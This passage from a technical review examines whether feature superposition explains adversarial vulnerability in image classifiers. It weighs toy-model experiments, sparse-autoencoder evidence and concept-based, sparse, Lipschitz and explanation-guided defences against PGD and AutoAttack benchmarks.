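The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from the other features. The product vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

On ordinary pictures, interference does little harm because most features are absent. A photograph of a harbour contains no fur or keyboards, so most of the aᵢ are zero. A network can also subtract a small constant from each reading and set negative results to zero, which removes weak interference. Superposition is hard to avoid in common classifiers. For example, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet calculates 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference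 Between Features in Superposition*).

An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary pictures never produce. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how small changes to many overlapping features add up to a larger change in one. Suppose 100 features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature the attacker wants to raise. Increasing one of them by 0.05 raises the target feature by only 0.005, but increasing all 100 raises it by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument about pixels. The false activations in one layer also feed into the next, so the effect can grow from layer to layer.

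### A worked example

One example is a network that receives evidence for four classes and compresses it into two dimensions. The directions for classes 1 to 4 are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so classes 1 and 3 are opposite each other, as are classes 2 and 4. The network multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class, adds the results, and scores every class by how far the resulting point lies in that class's direction.

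With evidence of (1, 0.4, 0, 0), the point is (1, 0.4) and class 1 wins. The attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.35 along (−1, 1, 1, −1), which changes each value by 0.175:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score before the attack | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.175 | −0.175 |
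| Score after the attack | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.65 | −0.75 |

The network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Class 1 was originally ahead by 0.6. The changes to classes 1 and 2 reduce its lead by 0.35, and the changes to classes 3 and 4 reduce it by another 0.35. The attack also works if evidence cannot be negative. The attacker then leaves class 4 alone and changes the other three values by 0.202 each, and class 2 wins by 0.602 to 0.596.

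With four dimensions, each class can have a direction at right angles to the others, and its score equals its evidence. Changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4 no longer helps the attacker. The best perturbation of length 0.35 lowers class 1's score and raises class 2's by 0.247 each, so class 1 still leads, 0.753 to 0.647. The attacker needs a perturbation longer than 0.424 to change the prediction to class 2, and class 2 then has the most evidence too.

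### A hundred features in twenty units

Nobody knows the true list of features in a trained image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore started with a toy model from 2022 whose features are known in advance. The model compresses 100 feature values into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

x is the list of feature values, W is the matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the column's length is about 1 if the model stores that feature and close to 0 if it does not. Dividing the sum of all squared weights by 20 therefore gives approximately the number of features per dimension, which the paper uses as its measure of superposition.

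Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features are present. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the model stores more of them. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of inputs, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. With a second attack, calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

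The one clear exception was that vulnerability dipped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, as in the worked example. This may be because each feature then interferes with only one other, which leaves the attacker less interference to add up. Vulnerability therefore depends on more than the number of features per dimension.

One weakness of this experiment is that changing how often features are present also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because an attack has fewer ways to affect the output when fewer features are active.

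They then tested whether cause and effect run the other way by training the models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For the same kind of data, this adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the example they show in detail, it also roughly halved the average interference between features. Many of the adversarially trained models were more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

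The evidence from real networks is much less direct. Gorton and Lewis used published ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of several layers. These are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. When allowed the same number of directions per picture, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks with smaller errors. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer and less entangled features should be easier to rebuild.

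There is at least one other explanation, although they could think of none. A network that ignores fine detail may have simpler outputs, which would be easier to rebuild even if none of its directions had overlapped. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also regard untested alternative explanations as a limit on this evidence.

Attacked pictures also activated more of the autoencoders' directions. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active directions rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. The increase under PGD could mean that attacks work through many unrelated features, but it could also mean that the autoencoders, which were trained on ordinary pictures, describe unfamiliar ones inefficiently.

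### Predicting attacks from the weights

Gorton and Lewis's toy model reconstructs its input rather than classifying it. Stevinson and colleagues studied a classifier like the one in the worked example. Its input contains one or more pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

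The most effective attack follows from the weights. Let E be the matrix that turns the input into the hidden point, and let w_c be the direction along which the network reads class c. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class k over class j by (w_k − w_j) · Eδ. For a given length of δ, this change is largest when

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the worked example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). The attack consists of its dot products with the four class directions, which are −1, 1, 1 and −1.

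Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations given by this formula with those PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, whereas random perturbations scored 0. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradients matched the formula less closely, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes.

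The agreement with PGD is weaker evidence than it seems, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient is built from the same products of weights as the formula. The formula also holds when no directions overlap, in which case the attack it predicts leaves all the other classes unchanged. Changing the amount of compression gives stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing which class had the most evidence.

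The next table shows adversarial accuracy for perturbations of size 0.2:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% probably because the networks make a few ordinary errors and some perturbations change the correct class. Adversarial accuracy falls as the network stores more classes per dimension, and extra width raises it a great deal. It was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

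In another experiment, which resembles a small-scale concept constraint, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. This removed one route of attack, but the other classes still interfered with each other, and attacks between them still worked.

Superposition may also explain why some attacks fool several networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and tested each network's attacks on the others. When the evidence for different classes was statistically independent, the networks learned different arrangements of directions, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

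### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. The network's weights include the directions from which it reads the class scores, so this is one place in a real classifier where researchers can measure overlap exactly.

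An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also shifts the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. Stevinson and colleagues checked whether the overlaps between class directions predict these shifts. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores have to change for the attack to succeed. The correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

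This shows that attacks move the hidden point roughly from one class direction towards another. Once the point moves that way, the other scores have to change according to their overlaps, because the network calculates all the scores from the same few numbers. A high correlation therefore does not show that the attack would have failed without the overlap.

The accuracies are more informative on this question. The attack is PGD with a budget of 2/255. The overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between two class directions. The last column gives accuracy on images with ordinary defects such as blur and noise.

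| Dimensions before the class scores | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures changes with clean accuracy while adversarial accuracy hardly changes. But the same figures suggest that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause of vulnerability either. Reducing the overlap by four fifths raised clean accuracy by more than 31 points and adversarial accuracy by only two. Of the pictures that the network labeled correctly without an attack, the share it still labeled correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Earlier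 layers may still contain a lot of overlap that an attacker can exploit.

Features can also overlap in networks without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers of this kind and varied weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small. When they increased it twentyfold, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty meant to simplify a network can therefore push its features closer together, so regularisation does not necessarily reduce interference.

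Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but that they have not shown it to be necessary. The toy classifiers show that it is sufficient, because they became vulnerable as soon as their directions overlapped. A network without overlap could still be vulnerable, for instance because it relies on non-robust features.

### What overlap predicts for the two accuracies

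If overlap is a major cause of vulnerability, it should also help explain the loss of clean accuracy. In a layer of fixed width, removing all overlap limits the number of features to the number of dimensions. The network in the worked example could then store only two of its four features, and could no longer tell class 3 from class 4. A wider layer has room for all the features, so the network should be able to become robust without losing useful ones.

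Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off is fundamental and unavoidable, because superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one. Superposition can greatly reduce the number of dimensions a network needs. In an experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with only two dimensions before the class scores still reached 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.2% with ten.

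The second half of the prediction fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less in a wide network than in a narrow one. However, a wider network can also learn a more complicated decision boundary, so that result does not show that overlap was the reason. The vision transformers fit the prediction poorly, because widening their last layer raised clean accuracy without making them much more robust. But they had no adversarial training, so nothing in their training encouraged them to use the extra width for robustness.

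A direct test would reduce the overlap in a trained classifier of fixed width and measure both accuracies. Gorton and Lewis write that they had no way to do this in a real network. Shi and colleagues say it is still unresolved whether reducing overlap at fixed capacity can improve robustness while preserving performance. In the best available experiment, no attacks succeeded against the toy classifier, but the overlap disappeared because the layer had become wide enough for every class.

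### Feature counts in narrow and wide networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to direction i, the effective number of features is

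F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one direction has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2 features. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

The effect of adversarial training depended on task difficulty and network size. On tasks with two classes, adversarially trained networks had up to twice as many features as standard ones. On tasks with ten classes, they had up to 60% fewer, particularly in early layers. Among networks with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, those with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

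In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number of features by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. When the network was a quarter of its usual width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it have to drop some.

This supports the part of the prediction about capacity, since adversarial training reduces the number of features in narrow networks but not necessarily in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that becoming robust without losing performance may require enough capacity for additional features. But their results contradict the idea that a network can become robust only by reducing superposition, because features per neuron and robustness increased together in the wide networks.

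The contradiction may be smaller than it appears. Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to a standard network, and a wide layer can gain features without forcing any to overlap if it still has more neurons than features. Counting features also doesn't measure the angles between their directions, and the dip for opposite pairs in Gorton and Lewis's toy model shows that this arrangement matters. The two studies of ResNet-18 also used very different tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same network could have too few neurons to keep its features separate on ImageNet but more than enough on CIFAR-10.

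One or both measures may also be misleading. Sparse autoencoders can find different numbers of features in the same network depending on their size and settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using their figures only for comparisons. Some of their results fit neither pattern neatly. On three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features, while stronger training reduced it.

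### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) returned to the toy model with 100 features and 20 units to find out which features disappear. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features stood for non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the model with standard training dropped none.

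Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes fragile features and that superposition falls because fewer features remain. On this account, less overlap is a side effect of robust training. A concept constraint that moves a feature's direction away from the others will therefore not make the feature robust if it is fragile in itself.

However, the design of the experiment makes this outcome very likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, which the strong features largely determine. With the published settings, this is roughly five to eight times the value of an active weak feature, so the attacker could erase or fake any weak feature. The model also loses little by dropping one. The loss depends on squared errors and the strong features are 30 times as large, so dropping a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much error as dropping a strong one. But in photographs,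 many weak patterns may together be valuable, as they are in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more harmfully than the kept ones. This is weak evidence, because a feature counted as dropped only if its vector had almost no length, and the direction of such a vector means little.

Varying the width would be more informative. In this setting, an attacker could directly overwrite a weak feature even if it had its own dimension, so extra units would not make it usable under attack. If a feature is fragile only because it shares its dimension with others, extra units should make it usable again. Stevinson and colleagues take the second view, arguing that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network represents it. Both kinds of feature probably exist in real classifiers, and nobody has measured how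 much each contributes to clean accuracy.

### Clean neurons and overlapping directions

Several studies from late 2026 question whether networks mix features as much as researchers had assumed. Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 resulted from problems with its architecture and weak tools for studying it, not from superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were with ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data.

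Related studies of language models support the same conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. Owen Lewis, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the 2025 paper that attributes adversarial examples to superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

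*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the broader conclusion. For 23 open language models, it measures how many neurons each model needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

Shi and colleagues point out that a network can have mixed neurons even when its features don't overlap. If the features lie at right angles to each other but are rotated relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to several features. In the worked example, the features overlap even though each of the four inputs and four outputs stands for exactly one class. The attack succeeds because the information passes through only two dimensions between input and output.

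Real networks have similar bottlenecks. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, each block has 1,536 neurons that write to a shared space of 384 dimensions, so their output directions could not all be at right angles even if every neuron had a single function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) similarly argues that even with a perfect list of features, a language model would still have to write and read them through a space with too few dimensions.

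Cammarata's result bears more directly on overlap within a single layer of neurons. If each neuron in a layer represents one concept and no concept is spread over several neurons, the concepts lie at right angles. A layer of interpretable neurons can still spread a concept over several of them. But the result weakens one of the main reasons for expecting heavy superposition in image classifiers, which was that they contained mixed neurons.

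Architectures newer than InceptionV1 are not robust by default either. For example, Carmon and colleagues' network had zero adversarial accuracy after standard training. If the neurons in such networks are as clean as Cammarata reports, either harmful overlap persists in the spaces between layers of neurons, or most of the vulnerability has another cause.

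## Direct comparisons of concept-based and constrained classifiers with ordinary ones

Researchers can test whether structured concepts help without first settling why networks are vulnerable. They can train one classifier with the structure and one without it, attack the images, and compare how many each still classifies correctly. The studies below test named concepts, rules applied to predicted attributes, and constraints on unnamed features. Some leave out adversarial training or an ordinary baseline, which limits what they can show about keeping both clean and adversarial accuracy high.

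### The same network with and without named concepts

Rasheed and colleagues compared networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their training. For the bird photographs, each network uses Inception V3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, to reduce a picture to 112 numbers. A single layer then turns these numbers into scores for the species. The sequential and joint bottleneck models are trained to make the numbers match the labelled attributes, while the ordinary network is trained only to predict the species. Because only the bottleneck models receive the attribute labels, the comparison tests the labels and the structure together.

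The ordinary network had the highest clean accuracy on birds, as it did in Koh and colleagues' experiments, where it led the sequential model by about seven percentage points.

Without adversarial training, the ordinary network also led under PGD at budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001, at most about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. The sequential model led at larger budgets. At 0.005 it was 10.7 points ahead of the ordinary network and 9.0 points ahead of the joint model, so the joint model gained less than two points from its concepts. This fits the researchers' suspicion that joint training lets the model use non-robust features.

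Networks with standard training usually have almost no adversarial accuracy at 8/255, about six times this budget, so the sequential model's lead may not hold at the budgets most studies use. This part of the study also used only PGD, which can overestimate adversarial accuracy when a network's gradients are misleading.

Rasheed and colleagues then trained all three models on a mix of clean and attacked pictures. The ordinary network now outperformed the bottleneck models by about nine points on birds. It also did better at attack budgets not used in training and against two other attacks, C&W and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that fools the model, so its advantage is unlikely to be specific to PGD.

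They attribute the gap to an ordinary network's ability to adapt more freely, because it is not tied to a fixed list of concepts. The training procedure may also contribute. Their formula for adversarial training contains only the class loss, but in sequential training the first part of the model learns from attribute labels, before there is a class prediction to attack. They do not explain how they adapted the formula to this case, and they recommend attacking the concepts during training as future work. Training a sequential model that way might close part of the gap. The nine-point gap is therefore stronger evidence against these particular bottlenecks than against bottlenecks in general.

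The differences were smaller on a set of handwritten digits with concept labels. Without adversarial training, the sequential model led the ordinary network by 3.7 points at budgets above 0.1, but after adversarial training the ordinary network was slightly ahead. One of the "concepts" in this dataset is the digit itself, alongside properties such as curved lines and closed loops. The first part of the bottleneck therefore already classifies digits, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that differ from the class.

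Rasheed and colleagues also added more concepts to the digits one at a time. The joint model's adversarial accuracy stayed low at first, jumped when they added the fourth, and then rose and fell irregularly. They conclude that some concepts are more robust than others. Differences between training runs could produce a similar pattern.

### Whether a bottleneck must be less sensitive

Rasheed and colleagues also argue mathematically that a bottleneck reduces vulnerability, which they define as the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the picture. For a bottleneck, the chain rule gives

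∇ₓ h(g(x)) = ∇ₓ g(x) · ∇_c h(c), with c = g(x)

They expect the product to be smaller than an ordinary network's gradient, because g discards irrelevant variation and h works on a compressed version of the picture. But an ordinary network can also be written as h(g(x)), so the chain rule applies to it too, and the rule doesn't limit the size of either factor.

A detector can discard a lot of information and still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a detector for red wings goes from 0 to 1 when the average redness of the wing rises by 0.01, and the last layer multiplies its output by 0.5. The detector's gradient in that range is 100, so the overall gradient is 50. A network that uses redness directly, with a weight of 2, has a gradient of 2. The detector ignores nearly all differences between shades of red, but an attacker can flip its output with a tiny change to a wing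 whose colour is close to the threshold.

Their other argument uses information theory. The entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the class Y that remains for someone who knows the picture X. They measure the information that the concepts C filter out as

ΔI = H(Y|X, C) − H(Y|X)

The network calculates the concepts C from the image X, so C adds no information once X is known. The two entropies are therefore equal, and ΔI is zero for every network, robust or not.

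A better measure of compression would not settle the question either. Entropy is an average over ordinary pictures, whereas an attacker looks for the worst picture near a given one. Ilyas and colleagues showed with their mislabelled datasets that non-robust features carry information about the class, so a bottleneck could discard everything irrelevant to the class and still keep these features.

### Correcting wrong attributes

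In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) accept that an attacker can fool the concept detectors, so they try to recover the class from the attributes the attack leaves intact.

An attribute here is a property with several possible values, such as colour or shape. A neural network estimates the probability of each value of each attribute. A second component, the probabilistic circuit, learns from the training data how likely each class is for each combination of values. In an earlier model, the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), the probability of class y for picture x is

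P(y | x) = Σ over a of P(a | x) · P(y | a)

where a runs through all combinations of attribute values. Suppose an attack on a no-entry sign changes the predicted combination from (red, circle, slash) to (blue, circle, slash). If no sign in the training data has this combination, the circuit may give "no entry" a very low probability, although two of the three attributes are still correct.

The robust version, RNPC, assigns such a combination to the nearest class. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. If d is the smallest distance between combinations that belong to different classes, the rule tolerates

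r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

wrong attributes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With d = 5, r is 2. A prediction with two wrong attributes differs from the correct combination in two places and from every combination of another class in at least three. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to repair damaged messages. RNPC then adds up over classes instead of single combinations:

score(y | x) = Σ over k of [ P(a in N(k) | x) · Σ over v in V(k) of P(y | v) ]

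V(k) contains the combinations that class k has in the training data. N(k), the neighbourhood of the class, contains these combinations and all unused ones within distance r of them.

Each picture in the MNIST-Add5 dataset shows five handwritten digits side by side. The digits are the attributes, and their sum is the class. Chen and Zhao used only ten of the 100,000 possible combinations, chosen so that any two differ in all five places. One is 6 3 7 4 6, with the sum 26, and another is 5 0 9 2 3, with the sum 19. If an attack makes the detectors read the first as 5 0 7 4 6, two digits are wrong, but the reading is still closer to the original than to the other combination. If the third digit also changes to 9, the reading is closer to 5 0 9 2 3, and the rule gives the wrong sum.

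On unaltered pictures, RNPC's accuracy was 99.51%, compared with 99.40% for NPC and 99.37% for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Chen and Zhao then attacked one digit at a time, using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.11 (about 28/255). NPC's adversarial accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. When they attacked two digits, RNPC was 37 percentage points ahead of the next best model. Its lead tended to shrink when the number of attacked digits exceeded r.

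Grouping combinations into neighbourhoods could reduce clean accuracy, and Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on this cost for an ideally trained RNPC. The limit is the average over all pictures of

max over k of d_TV( P̄(Y | V(k)), P(Y | x) )

where P̄ is the average class distribution for the combinations of class k. The total variation distance d_TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. On datasets with unambiguous classes this limit is useless. For a clear picture with the sum 26, the maximum includes the comparison with class 19, where the distance is 1. The distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem allows any loss at all. The low cost is an experimental result. RNPC's clean accuracy was 0.11 points above NPC's on the five digits and 0.08 points below it on traffic signs.

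A further experiment varied the neighbourhood size, r. Between r = 0 and r = 4, clean accuracy stayed close to 100%, and adversarial accuracy was highest at r = 2. At r = 5, the neighbourhoods were too large. Each contained every combination, so the picture no longer affected the answer, and clean and adversarial accuracy were both 29.9%. A classifier that always answers 26 would score about the same, because three of the ten combinations add up to 26. Such a classifier resembles the constant classifier in Zhang and colleagues' stripes example, whose answer no attack can change.

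MNIST-Add5 suits the rule unusually well because any one digit is enough to identify the whole combination, so after an attack on one digit, the other four each still identify it. Real classes are rarely so far apart. In the original German traffic sign dataset, some signs differ in only one attribute, so r is zero and the rule tolerates no mistakes. Chen and Zhao raised d to 3 by selecting some of the signs and merging them into four broad classes. Even then, RNPC was only about as robust as NPC, and the lead of both over the other concept models shrank as the attack budget grew.

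This apparently happened because an attack on one attribute also damaged the others. In this dataset, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a detector may use the shape to recognise the colour. Adversarial training of the attribute detectors weakened such links and made both NPC and RNPC more robust. The other concept models in that comparison apparently were not adversarially trained, so their lower scores are not evidence that the structure of NPC and RNPC improves robustness.

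Chen and Zhao suggest increasing d by listing an attribute more than once. For example, the combinations (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ in one place, but if the second attribute is listed twice, they become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which differ in two. This would help little if both copies came from the same detector, because one successful attack would change both.

The attack may also be too weak, because it maximises the error on chosen attributes, not on the final class. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker who has altered one digit can alter the other four just as much. RNPC stayed ahead even when the attack targeted all five digits, but an attacker who knows the rule would target the class score directly and look for the three digits that are easiest to change. The comparison also includes no ordinary network, so although the rule improves on other concept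 models under this attack, it is unknown whether any of them beats a network without concepts.

### Separate and sparse features

Other constraints require the features to be well separated or sparse, but leave them unnamed. RobustBench lists several CIFAR-10 classifiers of this kind. One is trained to push the features of different classes apart, and has 89.16% clean accuracy but only 0.28% adversarial accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Another is trained to group each class's features into clusters, and has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% adversarial accuracy. The leaderboard's reference network, which uses standard training, has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy.

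A third network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its clean accuracy is 79.28%, and its adversarial accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under further attacks. The networks have different architectures, so their clean accuracies are only roughly comparable. Their adversarial accuracies are low enough to show that separate or sparse features alone do not make a network robust.

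MeanSparse, the method behind the record models in Bunzel's comparison, adds sparsity to networks that have already had adversarial training. For each channel of features, it records the mean and standard deviation over the training pictures. Whenever a value lies close enough to the mean, it replaces the value with the mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean tell the network little about the picture but give an attacker room to act. The trained weights stay the same, which makes for an unusually clean comparison:

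| Robust network | Clean accuracy, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after | After, under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% → 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% → 93.24% | 71.07% → 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% → 75.13% | 42.67% → 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised adversarial accuracy by one to two points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But a feature that MeanSparse has fixed at its mean does not respond to small changes, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information. A stronger attack calculates the gradient using a smooth substitute for the step that fixes features at their mean. RobustBench reports that this attack brought both CIFAR-10 networks below the adversarial accuracy they had without MeanSparse, and that the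 same happened on CIFAR-100.

Bunzel's record figures of 75.28% and 44.78% are therefore too high. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse made the networks more robust on these two datasets, but they do not prove that it made them less robust, because every measured adversarial accuracy is an upper limit. On CIFAR-10, the highest adversarial accuracy that has held up is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues' network without the added sparsity.

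### Limits on how fast features can change

A Lipschitz constraint limits how far a network's features can move when the picture changes. If φ(x) stands for the features of picture x, the constraint is

D(φ(x), φ(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

where d measures the distance between pictures, D the distance between their features, and L is the Lipschitz constant. If the final classifier gives the same answer for all features within a distance ε of φ(x), the whole network gives the same answer for all pictures within ε/L of x. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, for example, no change of size 0.5 or less can alter the label.

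Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove this and combine the constraint with prototypes. Their model learns one typical point per class in the space of features and gives each picture the label of the nearest one. To encourage the Lipschitz property, they add random noise to each training picture x to get a neighbour y, and penalise the network by

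max(0, D(φ(x), φ(y)) − L · d(x, y))

This takes much less computation than adversarial training because it needs no attack, but random neighbours seldom lie in the direction that changes the features most. Suppose the features move ten times as far as the picture in one direction and do not react to changes in any other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so random noise typically has only about 1/55 of its length in that direction. This noise moves the features by about 0.18 times its length, which is well below the limit for L = 1, so the penalty is zero. An attacker who uses the sensitive direction moves the features by ten times the length of the perturbation. A low penalty during training therefore does not guarantee that the theorem applies.

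Khalid and Paaßen compared an ordinary network with three others that had the same convolutional layers and added the penalty, the prototypes, or both. None of the models was adversarially trained. All four had about the same clean accuracy, roughly 98% on MNIST and 70% on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Under a one-step attack, the model with both additions was consistently more accurate than the other three.

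The design separates the two parts well, but its networks reach only 70% on CIFAR-10, far below an ordinary ResNet-18, which is too low to show whether the constraint would reduce a good classifier's clean accuracy. The one-step attack is also weak. On MNIST, the combined model failed only under perturbations so large that people might no longer recognise the digits. Perturbations of that size could turn one digit into another, so high accuracy there probably reflects the attack's limits. On the colour images, changes that people would ignore still altered the model's answers, and Khalid and Paaßen call this level of robustness unsatisfactory.

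Strict robustness guarantees can lower clean accuracy. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network trained to make its robustness provable. Its proven adversarial accuracy is 32.24%, close to the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack, so the guarantee is tight. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, probably partly because the network is small, with just five layers.

### Guiding where a network looks

The remaining approach constrains which parts of a picture a network relies on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the regions that most increase the score of a class. Their training loss is

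L = L_cls + 0.5 · L_adv + L_egl + L_reg

L_cls is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures. L_adv penalises differences in predictions and heat maps between a picture and its attacked version. L_egl compares the heat map with a guide map that marks the regions the network should use. L_reg trains the network on blends of two pictures from the same class and keeps the heat maps small and consistent.

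The guide map is a greyscale copy of the picture, so researchers don't have to mark the objects by hand. It is a crude guide because the brightest region may be the background instead of the object, as in a picture of a crow against a bright sky.

Chen and colleagues tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on eight image datasets, four of everyday objects and four of animals from camera traps. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255). Compared with standard training, their method raised adversarial accuracy on all eight datasets, for example from 4.2% to 55.7% on the object dataset LabelMe. Clean accuracy rose on five datasets and fell by at most 1.1 percentage points on the other three. They report that their method's adversarial accuracy was also far higher than that of six other methods.

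None of those six is ordinary adversarial training with PGD, so most of the advantage could come from the attacks used in training. The study's tests of its own components are more informative, because each removes only L_adv or only the guide map. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy. The first three rows are sets of objects and the others are camera-trap locations.

| Pictures | Guide map without L_adv | L_adv without guide map | Both |
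|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 80.18% / 11.32% | 74.05% / 55.66% | 78.74% / 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 82.58% / 7.42% | 82.15% / 55.23% | 83.61% / 52.19% |
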